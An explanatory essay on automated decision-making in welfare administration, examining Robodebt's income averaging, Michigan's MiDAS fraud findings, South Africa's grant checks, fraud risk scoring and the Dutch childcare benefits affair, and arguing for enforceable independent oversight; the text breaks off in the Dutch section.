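# Automated decisions in social assistance and the case for independent oversight

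## What do automated benefits systems decide, and who checks them?

Governments pay unemployment benefit, pensions, housing support and disability payments to a large part of their populations, and software now does much of the work of deciding who gets what. Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software, whether or not it is artificial intelligence, to make an administrative decision or determine a step in one. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), defines ADM as technology that automates a decision-making process. Statutes usually call this technology a "computer program".

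Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-27* (2025) reports that the agency, which runs Australia's social security, child support and health payments, processed 468.5 million claims in 2023-24. It also reports that the agency was using more than 600 automated processes in October 2024.

### One claim, from application to debt

Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, merges six older benefits and tax credits into a single monthly payment. A claim is convenient to follow because the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) designed the benefit to run online from the start. Griffiths's study *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making*, first published in 2021, describes the steps in a claim.

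When someone who has just lost a job applies online, software compares their answers with outside records of identity, address, income and occupancy. Further automatic checks confirm that any children exist and verify housing and childcare costs. At this stage the software mostly affects speed. Under the first identity service, Gov.UK Verify, only a third of applicants could prove who they were online, and the others had to bring documents to a Jobcentre. The official statistics on late payment did not include that delay, because a claim did not go live until the identity check was complete. Officials also still make many decisions by hand, according to *You reap what you code* (2023) by the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity.

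DWP works out entitlement in arrears, so the first payment takes at least five weeks to arrive. Claimants who cannot wait may ask for an advance, which is a loan. DWP paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record published by DWP, describes a machine-learning model that assesses each request for fraud risk before any money is paid. The model does not refuse requests, but it selects the riskiest for staff to review.

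Software calculates the monthly payment without an official's involvement. It takes the earnings that employers have reported to the tax authority, disregards an initial amount for parents and some disabled people, and reduces the payment by a fixed share of the rest. That share was 63 per cent when Griffiths wrote, so £500 of countable earnings reduced the benefit by £315. A mistake in an employer's return leads directly to a mistake in the payment. The tax authority acknowledged that around 10 per cent of payroll schemes had data-quality problems, and disputes over earnings data affected up to 5,700 people a month.

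Once payments begin, DWP compares records from different sources, a process called data matching, to look for undeclared savings, income or partners. Claimants must report a new job, baby or address through an online journal. They must also accept, online, a "claimant commitment" that sets how many hours they will work or look for work. Claimants who do not accept it can lose the payment. Jobcentre staff supervise these conditions in Britain, but under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework a missed obligation can suspend a payment or bring a financial penalty with no human decision maker involved, according to Alston's (2019) *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, written for the UN General Assembly. Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the Australian government was about to restart the scheme's most severe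 penalties in October 2026, more than two years after it began suspending them.

The last step is dealing with debt. If DWP has paid too much, software deducts the excess from later payments, along with advances, rent arrears, fines and child maintenance. Claimants must repay even when the department made the mistake, which was not so under the older benefits. In 2019-20 DWP overpaid 9.4 per cent of Universal Credit, or £1.7 billion. Australia's Robodebt scheme automated the same step, raising debts against welfare recipients by averaging their annual income.

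### Rules, scores and the trouble with the word "AI"

Most of the software in that sequence is rules-based, meaning it applies fixed instructions that people wrote, such as the earnings formula, and always produces the same result from the same inputs. The model for advances is statistical and produces a risk score, a number that ranks people by how likely they seem to be in error or committing fraud. Data matching generally uses fixed rules, but agencies use it for the same purpose as risk scores.

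A rules-based system and a risk score fail in different ways. If a rule misstates the law, everyone whose circumstances trigger it gets the wrong result every month, and a lawyer can in principle find the error by comparing the rule with the statute. A risk score has no such rule to compare. Some of the people it ranks highest will have done nothing wrong (false positives), and nobody can tell how many, or whether they come disproportionately from one group, without data on what reviewers found.

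Risk scores are a small part of benefits automation, though they get most of the public attention. About 95 per cent of Services Australia's automations are rules-based. Some process a claim from beginning to end, which the agency calls straight-through processing. In partial claim automation, an officer does the tasks that need judgement and the software then completes the claim. In Britain, a written answer of July 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, named the advances model as the only machine-learning model that DWP had deployed at scale in live service. DWP also scores every recipient of housing benefit, an older rent subsidy, for the likely accuracy of the award, according to *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*.

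Official assurances about AI are less informative than they look, because they can be true while software works out how much a family receives that month. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* says, "We do not use AI to process claims", but its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* explains that automation does process some basic claims with predictable and repeatable outcomes. DWP's *Personal information charter* likewise promises that the department does not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying a payment.

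What counts as AI is also unsettled. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, has one definition of AI but has classified two fixed-rule systems differently. *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries* (OECD, 2025) describes Robodebt as automated "albeit not AI". A companion OECD study, *Effective use of AI in Social Security*, counts as AI a Catalan tool that checks whether poor households qualify for protection from having their energy cut off, although the tool follows predefined rules and does not learn from data.

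Most of the known scandals came from systems that few people would call AI. Robodebt used only arithmetic. Ontario, Canada, built its system on an off-the-shelf IBM package, and the auditor-general reported 1,132 cases of wrong eligibility decisions and payment amounts under it, involving about 140 million Canadian dollars. The main exception is the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which tax officials used risk profiles that treated dual nationality as a sign of fraud. An oversight law that covered only AI would apply to the Dutch system but probably miss the other two, or leave the agency to argue about whether its system counted as AI.

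### How common it is, and why governments want it

The OECD's 2025 report is the broadest survey of AI in welfare administration. By May 2025, an EU observatory had identified 58 uses of AI in social protection by national governments, 40 by local governments and 17 by regional ones. The US Department of Health and Human Services listed around 270 uses across all its work in 2024, about half of them office tasks such as summarising documents. At least ten OECD countries run chatbots for social services, and almost half of public employment services use AI, mainly to match jobseekers with vacancies. The OECD finds that many of these projects are small and experimental. But because the report counts AI, its figures leave out most of the rules-based software that calculates and stops payments, and so understate the extent of automation.

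Governments have serious reasons to automate benefits decisions. Services Australia handles around 10 million customer interactions a week and wants to pay people faster, treat similar cases consistently, cut costs and free its staff for people with complex needs. Canada's emergency payments during the pandemic left a backlog of older claims awaiting recalculation, and the responsible ministry used a model to predict which recalculations were likely to change what a claimant received. In Catalonia, more than half of eligible households were probably missing out on energy protection before the automated check, because they could not manage the paperwork. Caseworkers can also be biased against minorities, according to research cited by the OECD, and this is most likely where the rules leave room for judgement.

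Universal Credit's monthly earnings feed was meant to fix a problem with an earlier tax credit, under which families had to forecast a year's income and many later had to pay money back. JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, says in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) that automation is causing significant errors in many cases, but that DWP should also automate some manual processes for claimants' sake.

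Savings have been harder to find. According to Griffiths, by 2018 Universal Credit cost four times as much to run as DWP had originally forecast. Alston writes that agencies also have motives they seldom advertise, such as cutting staff and the prestige of using the latest technology, and that digitisation has often come with smaller welfare budgets and stricter conditions. His report draws on some 60 submissions from governments, charities, academics and others. It is good evidence of the kinds of failure that occur but gives little idea of how often. Alston concedes that it focuses on the risks, because the technology already has plenty of advocates.

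Across 27 countries in the OECD's 2024 survey, 40 per cent of respondents thought that using AI to help process and approve benefit applications was good for users, and 25 per cent thought it was not.

### Why a benefit is not like a loan application

Private firms also automate decisions about people, such as online credit decisions, an example the UK's Information Commissioner's Office gives in *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*. A refused borrower can try another lender, but people who depend on a benefit can get it only from the state and often cannot opt out of its software, as the Australian MP Kate Chaney points out in *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (2026).

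Chaney also argues that government makes these decisions at the scale of a population. A careless caseworker harms the people on one caseload, but a faulty rule repeats its error in every case that fits it. At Services Australia's volumes, an error in one claim in a thousand would produce 468,500 wrong results a year.

*You reap what you code* (Mears, 2024) describes Universal Credit as all that stands between some families and destitution. If the payment stops, rent and food become a problem within days, but a correction can take weeks or months. Alston finds that digital systems often respond slowly to such emergencies. He also finds that they have reversed the burden of accountability, so claimants have to prove, usually online, that they deserve support, whereas the state used to have to justify withholding it. This is hard for someone who can't afford a lawyer or a phone contract.

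### The checks that already exist

The closest check on an automated decision is the caseworker, who may notice that a result makes no sense. That helps only if the caseworker has human override, the legal and practical power to replace the system's result. Australian aged-care assessors lack this power even when they think an outcome is clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Ontario caseworkers reportedly resorted to deception to get fair results from the software.

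A claimant who objects usually starts with internal review, in which the same agency looks at its decision again. CPAG explains that in Britain this step, called mandatory reconsideration, must come before an appeal. The appeal goes to a tribunal, which in many systems examines the facts afresh and can make a new decision, a process called merits review. Courts rule on whether the agency acted lawfully, and a Polish court struck down a scheme for classifying unemployed people. A decision is not exempt from these routes just because a computer made it. Australian social security law, quoted in HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), treats a computer program's decision as that of the departmental Secretary.

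Three kinds of public body can look beyond a single case. An ombudsman investigates complaints about administration and can usually recommend remedies but not order them; the aged-care criticism came from an ombudsman. A national or provincial audit office, such as Ontario's, examines whether public bodies manage their programmes and money properly. A data protection authority, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, enforces the rules on the use of personal data, which cover much of profiling and data matching but not whether a payment was the right amount.

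### What "enforceable" adds

In an appeal, a person challenges a decision about their own case. Where a tribunal can substitute its own decision, the agency has to pay what the tribunal awards, but it does not necessarily have to do anything for other people with the same error in their records.

An audit systematically examines a system against stated legal and technical criteria and reports the result. The Australian National Audit Office, for example, proposes in *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making* to ask whether Services Australia has effective oversight and risk management for its automated social security decisions, whether it is implementing selected initiatives effectively, and whether the decisions are transparent and subject to suitable quality checks. An audit is enforceable when the auditor can compel the agency and its vendor to hand over code, data and records,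 and when the agency has a deadline for correcting the problems found, so that it cannot simply ignore them.

The Open Government Partnership, an international alliance of governments and civil society groups, defines accountability in its guide *Automated Decision-Making, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence*. Under this definition, public institutions must justify their actions, act on criticism and take responsibility when they break laws or commitments. Accountability is enforceable when someone outside the institution can impose a consequence, such as repayment, a fine or a court order.

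Third-party oversight means checks by a public or private body that is independent of both the agency that runs a system and the vendor that built it. The oversight is enforceable if that body can order the agency to change the system or switch it off. Services Australia has committed to immediately pausing any system that stops meeting its assurance requirements, but this is not third-party oversight because the agency itself judges whether a system meets them.

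## What goes wrong when a data match is treated as proof?

Data matching can show only that two records differ. The cause may be undeclared work, but it may also be a late payroll return, a mistyped date, or two agencies measuring income over different periods, in which case both records can be right. An agency that treats a mismatch as a lead asks the employer or the claimant for an explanation before deciding. Governments in Australia, the United States and South Africa have instead let software make decisions directly from mismatches.

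The steps are much the same in each country. The software treats a record from another body, such as the tax office, an employer or a bank, as the true account of a person's income and uses it to calculate what the person should have received. The result takes effect unless the person can disprove it, usually online and by a deadline. People who have done nothing wrong may fail to respond because they have moved, fallen ill or thrown away the payslips years ago.

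Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented example, because two class action settlements and a royal commission have put its workings on the public record.

### What averaging does to a year's pay

Australian law bases many benefits on a person's income in each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings every two weeks, and someone with irregular shifts may be entitled to a different amount each time. The tax office's figures come from employers and cover a longer period, typically a year. To compare the two, Robodebt used income averaging, which divided the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment approving the first settlement, Justice Murphy (2021) wrote that the weakness of this method should have been obvious to ministers and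 senior officials, since many people on benefits do casual, part-time or intermittent work.

A simplified example shows the error. A person works for the first 10 fortnights of the year at $1,560 a fortnight, loses the job, and claims benefit for the remaining 16 (amounts here and in the account of Robodebt are in Australian dollars). The person correctly reports no earnings while on benefit, and the tax record correctly shows $15,600 for the year. Averaging that total over 26 fortnights gives $600 in each, including the 16 when the person earned nothing.

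Suppose that recipients can earn $150 a fortnight before their benefit falls (the free area), and then lose 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar (the taper). The software would calculate that the person should have lost (600 − 150) × 0.5 = $225 in every fortnight on benefit. Over 16 fortnights, that makes an overpayment of 225 × 16 = $3,600, when the true overpayment is zero.

The size of the error depends on how the earnings are spread across the year. In the table, three people each earn $15,600, and the full benefit is $550 a fortnight.

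| Pattern of work | Benefit the person should lose | Benefit lost under averaging | False debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 every fortnight, on benefit all year | $5,850 | $5,850 | $0 |
| $1,560 for 10 fortnights, then 16 fortnights on benefit with no earnings | $0 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| $3,900 in each of four busy fortnights and nothing in the rest, on benefit all year | $2,200 | $5,850 | $3,650 |

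Averaging gives the right result only for the first person. The third person should lose the whole $550 in each of the four busy fortnights and nothing in the others, but averaging makes it look as if they had a modest income all year.

Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Someone who earns $300 every second fortnight should lose $75 in each of 13 fortnights, or $975 in all. The average is $150 a fortnight, exactly the free area, so the software would calculate no loss. But Robodebt sent letters only where its comparison pointed to an overpayment, so only errors against recipients became debts.

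Students were especially exposed to errors from averaging. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, pointed out in The Conversation that the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, so a student's summer job and term-time allowance can fall within the same tax year. He concluded that averaging was inconsistent with the social security policy governments had followed since the 1980s.

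### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme through Centrelink, its benefits service, from July 2015 to November 2019. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010-11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's prudential regulator, APRA.

In Murphy's account, when the comparison indicated an overpayment, the system automatically notified the person by letter that the tax office's information differed from what they had told Centrelink. The person had to confirm or update their income by a given date, or the government would rely on the tax office's figure, which might result in a debt. If the person sent too little information or none, the system assumed that their earlier fortnightly reports were wrong and that they had earned the money in equal instalments. A second letter then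 stated the debt and mentioned the right to a review.

To rebut the assumption, people needed payslips, bank statements or letters from former employers, sometimes for work done years before. Many had great difficulty getting them. Meanwhile, the department could deduct the debt from later benefits, take it from tax refunds or bank accounts, hand it to private debt collectors and add a penalty.

The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging alone. It had raised at least $1.763 billion of these debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each, and had collected about $751 million from some 381,000 of those people.

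These figures count people with unlawful debts, including some who had been overpaid, though nobody could tell from an average which ones. Of about 648,000 people in the first class action, about 202,000 had debts that the department had worked out, at first or on recalculation, largely from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence. Murphy thought their claims were weak. So the matching did turn up real overpayments, and the department could establish them lawfully when it checked what people had earned in each fortnight, but it didn't do this for the others.

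The harm went well beyond money. People who objected to the first settlement wrote of anxiety, hardship and shame at being treated as welfare cheats, and some described suicidal thoughts or the suicide of a relative. In the judgment approving the second settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) refers to many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt.

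### Five years of legal advice

The government received warnings that averaging was unlawful. The Department of Human Services paid benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the legislation. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual income for each fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Document library* lists internal advice of 18 December 2014 that the proposal was not within the legislation.

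In February 2015 Human Services sent ministers a minute that passed on part of this warning, including the advice that the law would need to change. But by 3 March the proposal going to Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it said that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income, which the royal commission found to be false. Cabinet approved the proposal, and the government announced it in the May 2015 budget as part of a package that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

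The doubts resurfaced in January 2017, when the scheme was already facing heavy public criticism but still had almost three years to run. Mark Gladman, a lawyer at Human Services, told a colleague that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to get advice from the government's own solicitors, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

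In August 2018 Social Services received advice on averaging from a private law firm, Clayton Utz. The royal commission found that the advice could mean the government was unlawfully taking money from recipients on a massive scale, yet Social Services did not urgently pass it to Human Services, the department collecting the money. According to Lawyers Weekly, the commission thought that disclosure at that point should have led Human Services to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, much sooner than it did, in August 2019. He advised that September that averaging alone gave no proper basis for a debt.

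A court could have settled the question earlier. Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne woman, had challenged a $40,000 debt in the Federal Court. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) describes how the department dropped the debt after receiving advice from a government solicitor in March 2019, so the court never ruled on averaging in her case. A tribunal had also rejected averaged debts about 29 times by May 2017, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The government conceded only in a second test case, *Amato v The Commonwealth*, when it agreed on 27 November 2019 to a court declaration that Deanna Amato's debt was invalid.

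### What the Royal Commission found

In August 2022, a new government set up a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) contains 57 recommendations, some about automation. It describes Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* when he received the report.

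Beach quotes long passages of the report that describe how the warnings got lost. Scott Morrison became social services minister in December 2014 and told an interviewer that he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Senior officials in both departments knew that he wanted savings, and the commission describes a sense of pressure spreading down through management. Ministers' statements and publicity often mentioned fraud and honest mistakes together.

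The commission held that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled. He had read in February that the law would have to change, but a few weeks later he took a proposal to Cabinet that contradicted this, without asking why. The commission also found that Alan Tudge, who became human services minister in February 2016, abused his power by using information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism. It found too that deception involving the Department of Social Services had influenced an Ombudsman's report on the scheme. Morrison and Tudge rejected the findings against them.

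The commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically. Finding the error in the formula did not require access to complicated code, and the departments' own lawyers had identified it before the first letter went out.

### Two settlements

Katherine Prygodicz and other recipients began a class action in November 2019. Centrelink had twice pursued Prygodicz for more than $14,000. In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund everything it had collected on averaged debts, and it later reduced the unpaid ones to zero. But it continued to argue in court that it was entitled to keep people's money if other evidence showed they had been overpaid.

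The parties settled on the first day of the trial, and Murphy approved the terms in June 2021. The government paid $112 million, including legal costs, and accepted a declaration that a debt was invalid if it rested only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned at a constant rate. The government paid refunds separately, so this money was mostly a substitute for interest. About 394,000 people were to share it, or less than $300 each. Murphy considered the result very favourable on the evidence he had. He saw little evidence that ministers or officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and thought "a stuff-up (even a massive one)" more likely than a conspiracy.

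The royal commission then made public many thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) explains that the government did not have to produce this evidence in the class action because it was not relevant to the claim as the lawyers had framed it. In September 2024 two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied for permission to appeal against the settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office. To prove it, a claimant must show that an official acted beyond their powers, knew this or was recklessly indifferent to it, and intended, foresaw or recklessly ignored the harm.

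After a mediation in July 2025, the government agreed to settle again, without admitting liability. Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, after setting aside the 2021 orders with both sides' consent. No court has tried the misfeasance claim. Beach noted that misfeasance is difficult to prove, but he thought the case was stronger for the years after 2017 and saw no great difficulty in holding the government responsible for its officials' actions.

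The government is to pay up to $548.5 million under this settlement, in addition to the $112 million:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation | $475 million |
| Running the settlement scheme | up to $60 million |
| Legal costs | up to $13.5 million |

Part of the compensation will go to Omni Bridgeway, the company that financed the appeal, rather than to claimants. It asked for $71.25 million, and Beach allowed $35 million. Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company is challenging that decision.

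Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. Anyone who lost money to a debt based wholly on averaging can take $1,750 without further evidence. People whose debts the government never collected, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had paid, can take $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some other loss. Individual assessment can bring more, including up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness or other personal injury. For the first time, people made ill by the death of someone close to them can claim if the Robodebt materially contributed to that death. Beach expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the assessed ones by the end of July 2028.

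Unlike the first settlement, this one pays only people who registered. Beach gives the number as about 116,000, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) as about 125,000. Both are well below a third of the 433,000 people with averaged debts. One objector told the court that poor or vulnerable people were unlikely to realise that they had to register. Another said that victims had to prove harm from a time when they were least able to afford a doctor or keep paperwork. Beach found the evidence rules proportionate because the fund is finite, but many people who once had to prove that they did not owe a debt must now prove that it harmed them.

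A payout could also have reduced the benefits of people who still receive them. Parliament addressed this with the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill, which passed on 17 September 2026 and received royal assent the next day, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records. When the government announced the legislation, it said it would exempt the compensation from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

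SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That appears to be the $1.763 billion in debts plus the two settlements, so nearly three-quarters of it is money the government had no lawful claim to, and it had collected less than half of that money. The settlements, at about $660 million, are a better measure of what the error added. Neither figure includes the cost of the staff and lawyers who ran, defended and then unwound the scheme.

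### Michigan: inferring fraud from silence

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Like Robodebt, it generated accusations that people owed money, but it also generated accusations that they had lied. MiDAS compared claimants' reports about their work with employers' reports and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two conflicted. One question asked whether the person had intentionally given false information to get benefits.

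Many of these questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Anyone who did not reply within ten days, or whose answers met the software's criteria, received a finding of fraud, often without any official reviewing the case. Lawyers for the claimants said the system also spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. This averaging, which Robodebt did over a longer period, would make someone laid off halfway through a quarter appear to have been working while claiming.

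Even perfect earnings data could not have supported these findings. Fraud requires that a person knew a statement was false, and an employer's wage return contains nothing about what a former employee knew. MiDAS treated a ticked box or an unanswered message as evidence of that knowledge. A fraud finding had much heavier consequences than an ordinary overpayment. The person had to repay the benefit, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount and interest at 12 per cent a year. For a disputed $2,000, the total could reach $10,000 before interest, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

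Fully automated findings ended in 2015, while a lawsuit was under way in federal court. The agency then reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made on its own and found that 93 per cent were wrong. A high rate of false positives can be acceptable in data matching if an investigator checks each match before anyone is harmed, but in Michigan false positives became fraud findings without that check.

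In 2015, claimants whose money the agency had seized sued the state in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. Much of the case was about whether they could sue for damages at all. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek money from the state for a breach of their constitutional right to due process, which includes notice of an accusation and a fair chance to answer it. The state agreed to settle for US$20 million that October.

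### South Africa: when any deposit counts as income

South Africa's social security agency, SASSA, misread bank accounts, whereas the agencies in Australia and Michigan misread earnings. In May 2020 SASSA introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, worth 370 rand (about US$23) a month, for people with no income and no other grant. The government estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, explains the system and the case against it in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

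New regulations in April 2022 limited applications to an online form and, in many cases, made the automated result final. The software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income, including any bank deposit. A bank record is good evidence that money arrived, but it does not show whose money it was or whether the person has to pay it back. As Gaffley notes, a deposit could be a temporary loan or money received on someone else's behalf. Poor households depend on such arrangements, so the test was likely to give wrong results most often among the people the grant was for. Applicants could appeal only online, which did not help people who had trouble getting online.

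According to Gaffley, the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and the government was able to cut the grant's budget by billions of rand. The fall does not measure wrong refusals, because the regulations changed several things at once and some people will have found work after the lockdowns. But the difference between the 5.6 million recipients and the 18.3 million people in the target group is too large to attribute to fraud or economic recovery without evidence, and the grant's rules left refused applicants to supply that evidence. A wrong refusal also appears in the agency's accounts as a saving, much as Robodebt's false debts counted towards a savings target, so an agency that looks only at its budget has little reason to look for mistakes.

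In July 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, went to court, arguing that the regulations and the application process irrationally and unfairly denied social assistance to millions of people legally entitled to it. The High Court agreed in January 2025. It declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised automated bank verification and database checks, and found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security.

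This ruling went further than the Australian declaration. The Federal Court's order concerned debts that officials had already raised, and left the government free to match data as long as it had proper evidence for each debt. The High Court ruled against the rules that gave the software its authority, so its decision could help people who had never gone to court. The government appealed, and as of 24 August 2026 the case was about to go before the Supreme Court of Appeal. Gaffley interprets the ruling to mean that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful, but that the state must monitor them to make sure they meet constitutional requirements.

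## What goes wrong when a risk score picks whom to investigate?

A risk score ranks people by how closely they resemble others whom officials have caught before, so someone who filled in every form correctly can still reach the top of the list. Unlike a data match, it doesn't require even a discrepancy between two records about the same person.

### From closed cases to a ranked list

An agency that builds a fraud model starts with cases it has already investigated. Each case has features, which are facts the agency held about the person before the investigation, such as age, rent, household size or time on benefit. It also has a label, which records what the official concluded, such as fraud or nothing wrong. A training program then searches for the combination of features that best separates the cases labelled as fraud from the others.

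In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, every feature gets a weight. The software adds up the weights that apply to a person and converts the total, z, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Someone whose total is −4 has a probability of 1.8 per cent. If the weight for single parents is 1.1, an otherwise identical single parent has a total of −2.9 and a probability of 5.2 per cent, nearly three times as high. The weight means only that officials recorded more irregularities among single parents in the old cases than among similar people with partners, not that anyone has decided single parents are dishonest. Newer methods that combine hundreds of small decision trees often predict better, but they have no short list of weights that a claimant or a lawyer could read.

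The agency tests the model on past cases held out of training, then scores everyone and sends the highest scorers to investigators. The cutoff often depends on how many people the staff have time to check rather than on the strength of the evidence against the last person selected.

According to the Department for Work and Pensions' public record, its model for Universal Credit advances uses characteristics of the claim as features and takes its labels from the outcomes of earlier advance requests.

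### Six times better than chance, and usually wrong

Suppose a benefit has 100,000 recipients, 2,000 of whom have an irregularity in their claim, and investigators have time to check 5,000 people. If they chose people at random, they would expect to find 100 irregularities. If they checked the 5,000 people chosen by the risk model, they would find 600.

| | Real irregularity | Nothing wrong | Total |
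|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 4,400 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,400 | 93,600 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The model finds six times as many irregularities as picking the same number of people at random would, yet 4,400 of the people it flags, or 88 per cent, have done nothing wrong. It also misses 70 per cent of the irregularities. It classifies 94.2 per cent of recipients correctly, but software that never flagged anybody would be correct for 98 per cent.

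Most of these false positives occur because irregularities are rare. Even a perfect model would include 3,000 innocent people in a list of 5,000, because only 2,000 people have irregularities to find. An agency can reduce false positives by checking fewer people, but then it misses more irregularities.

Suppose one group makes up 20 per cent of recipients and receives half the flags. The model flags 2,500 of that group's 20,000 members, or 12.5 per cent, and 2,500 of the other 80,000 people, or about 3.1 per cent. Agencies usually respond by citing the hit rate, the share of flagged people found to have an irregularity. If investigators find irregularities in 300 of the 2,500 people flagged in each group, the hit rate is 12 per cent for both, and the model seems to treat the groups alike.

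Equal hit rates don't show whether the two groups have the same rate of irregularities. Hit rates would be equal if the smaller group really had four times the rate of irregularities. They would also be equal if both groups had a rate of 2 per cent, and the model caught 300 of the 400 irregularities in the smaller group but only 300 of the 1,600 in the larger one. In both cases, an honest member of the smaller group is about four times as likely to be investigated as an honest member of the larger. To tell the two cases apart, the agency has to check a random sample of people from each group, including people with low scores.

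### How old suspicion gets into the labels

The labels record what investigators found, and investigators find irregularities only where they look. In the year before the agency has a model, both groups have the same 2 per cent rate of irregularities, but officials distrust the smaller group and make half of their 5,000 checks on it. They find 50 irregularities in each group.

The result depends on how the agency treats the people it did not check. If it trains the model only on checked cases, and officials chose those roughly at random within each group, the irregularity rate is 2 per cent in both groups and the model has no basis for scoring them differently. If it counts everyone else as honest, it records 50 irregularities among 20,000 people in one group and 50 among 80,000 in the other, so the smaller group looks four times as risky. If the agency then allocates next year's 5,000 checks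 in proportion to each person's apparent risk, it will again make 2,500 checks and find 50 irregularities in each group, and the new records will reinforce the mistake. If it instead sends every investigator to the people with the highest scores, it will check only the smaller group, and its records will soon contain no recent irregularities from the larger one.

Leaving unchecked people out of the training data doesn't always fix the problem. Officials may have checked only the most suspicious-looking members of one group but a representative sample of the other. They may also search one group's papers for longer, or record as fraud in one household what they would call a mistake in another. In the training data, the effects of these practices look the same as real differences in behaviour.

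Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, describes such loops in welfare offices well before they had machine learning. The offices watched poor people closely and used what they found to justify watching them more. Zajko therefore thinks that critics are often wrong to blame artificial intelligence. This is a fair point, but a model does extend one office's habits to every case in the country and expresses them as a number.

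### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands subsidises childcare for working parents according to their income. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and settles the account after the year ends. In 2013 the Dutch press reported that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claim benefits, and politicians demanded action. The authority set up an anti-fraud team and began using a model to score applications in the same year.

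Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a self-learning system, which adjusted its own weights as results came in, and reports that non-Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. An official manually checked high-scoring applications. This official was meant to act as a safeguard but received no explanation of the score, and so did not know why the software had singled out a family.

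The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported on the system in July 2020. It found the use of nationality in the model unlawful and discriminatory, since the tax authority needed to know only whether an applicant was living in the country lawfully. It also found that the tax authority had kept records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, and €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. (Neither case concerned SyRI, a government system for linking personal data that a Dutch court stopped in 2020.)

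*Everything, everywhere, all at once* (2025), an article by the British privacy campaign Big Brother Watch, points out that the model disproportionately flagged low-income and ethnic minority families without processing any "special category" data (the legal term for the most sensitive kinds of personal information). Special category data includes ethnic origin but not nationality, so banning its use would not have removed nationality, the model's most notorious feature.

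#### What the law and the officials added

A flag led to a check, but the tax authority's rule for missing proof of payment was what ruined families. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the benefit for the whole year.

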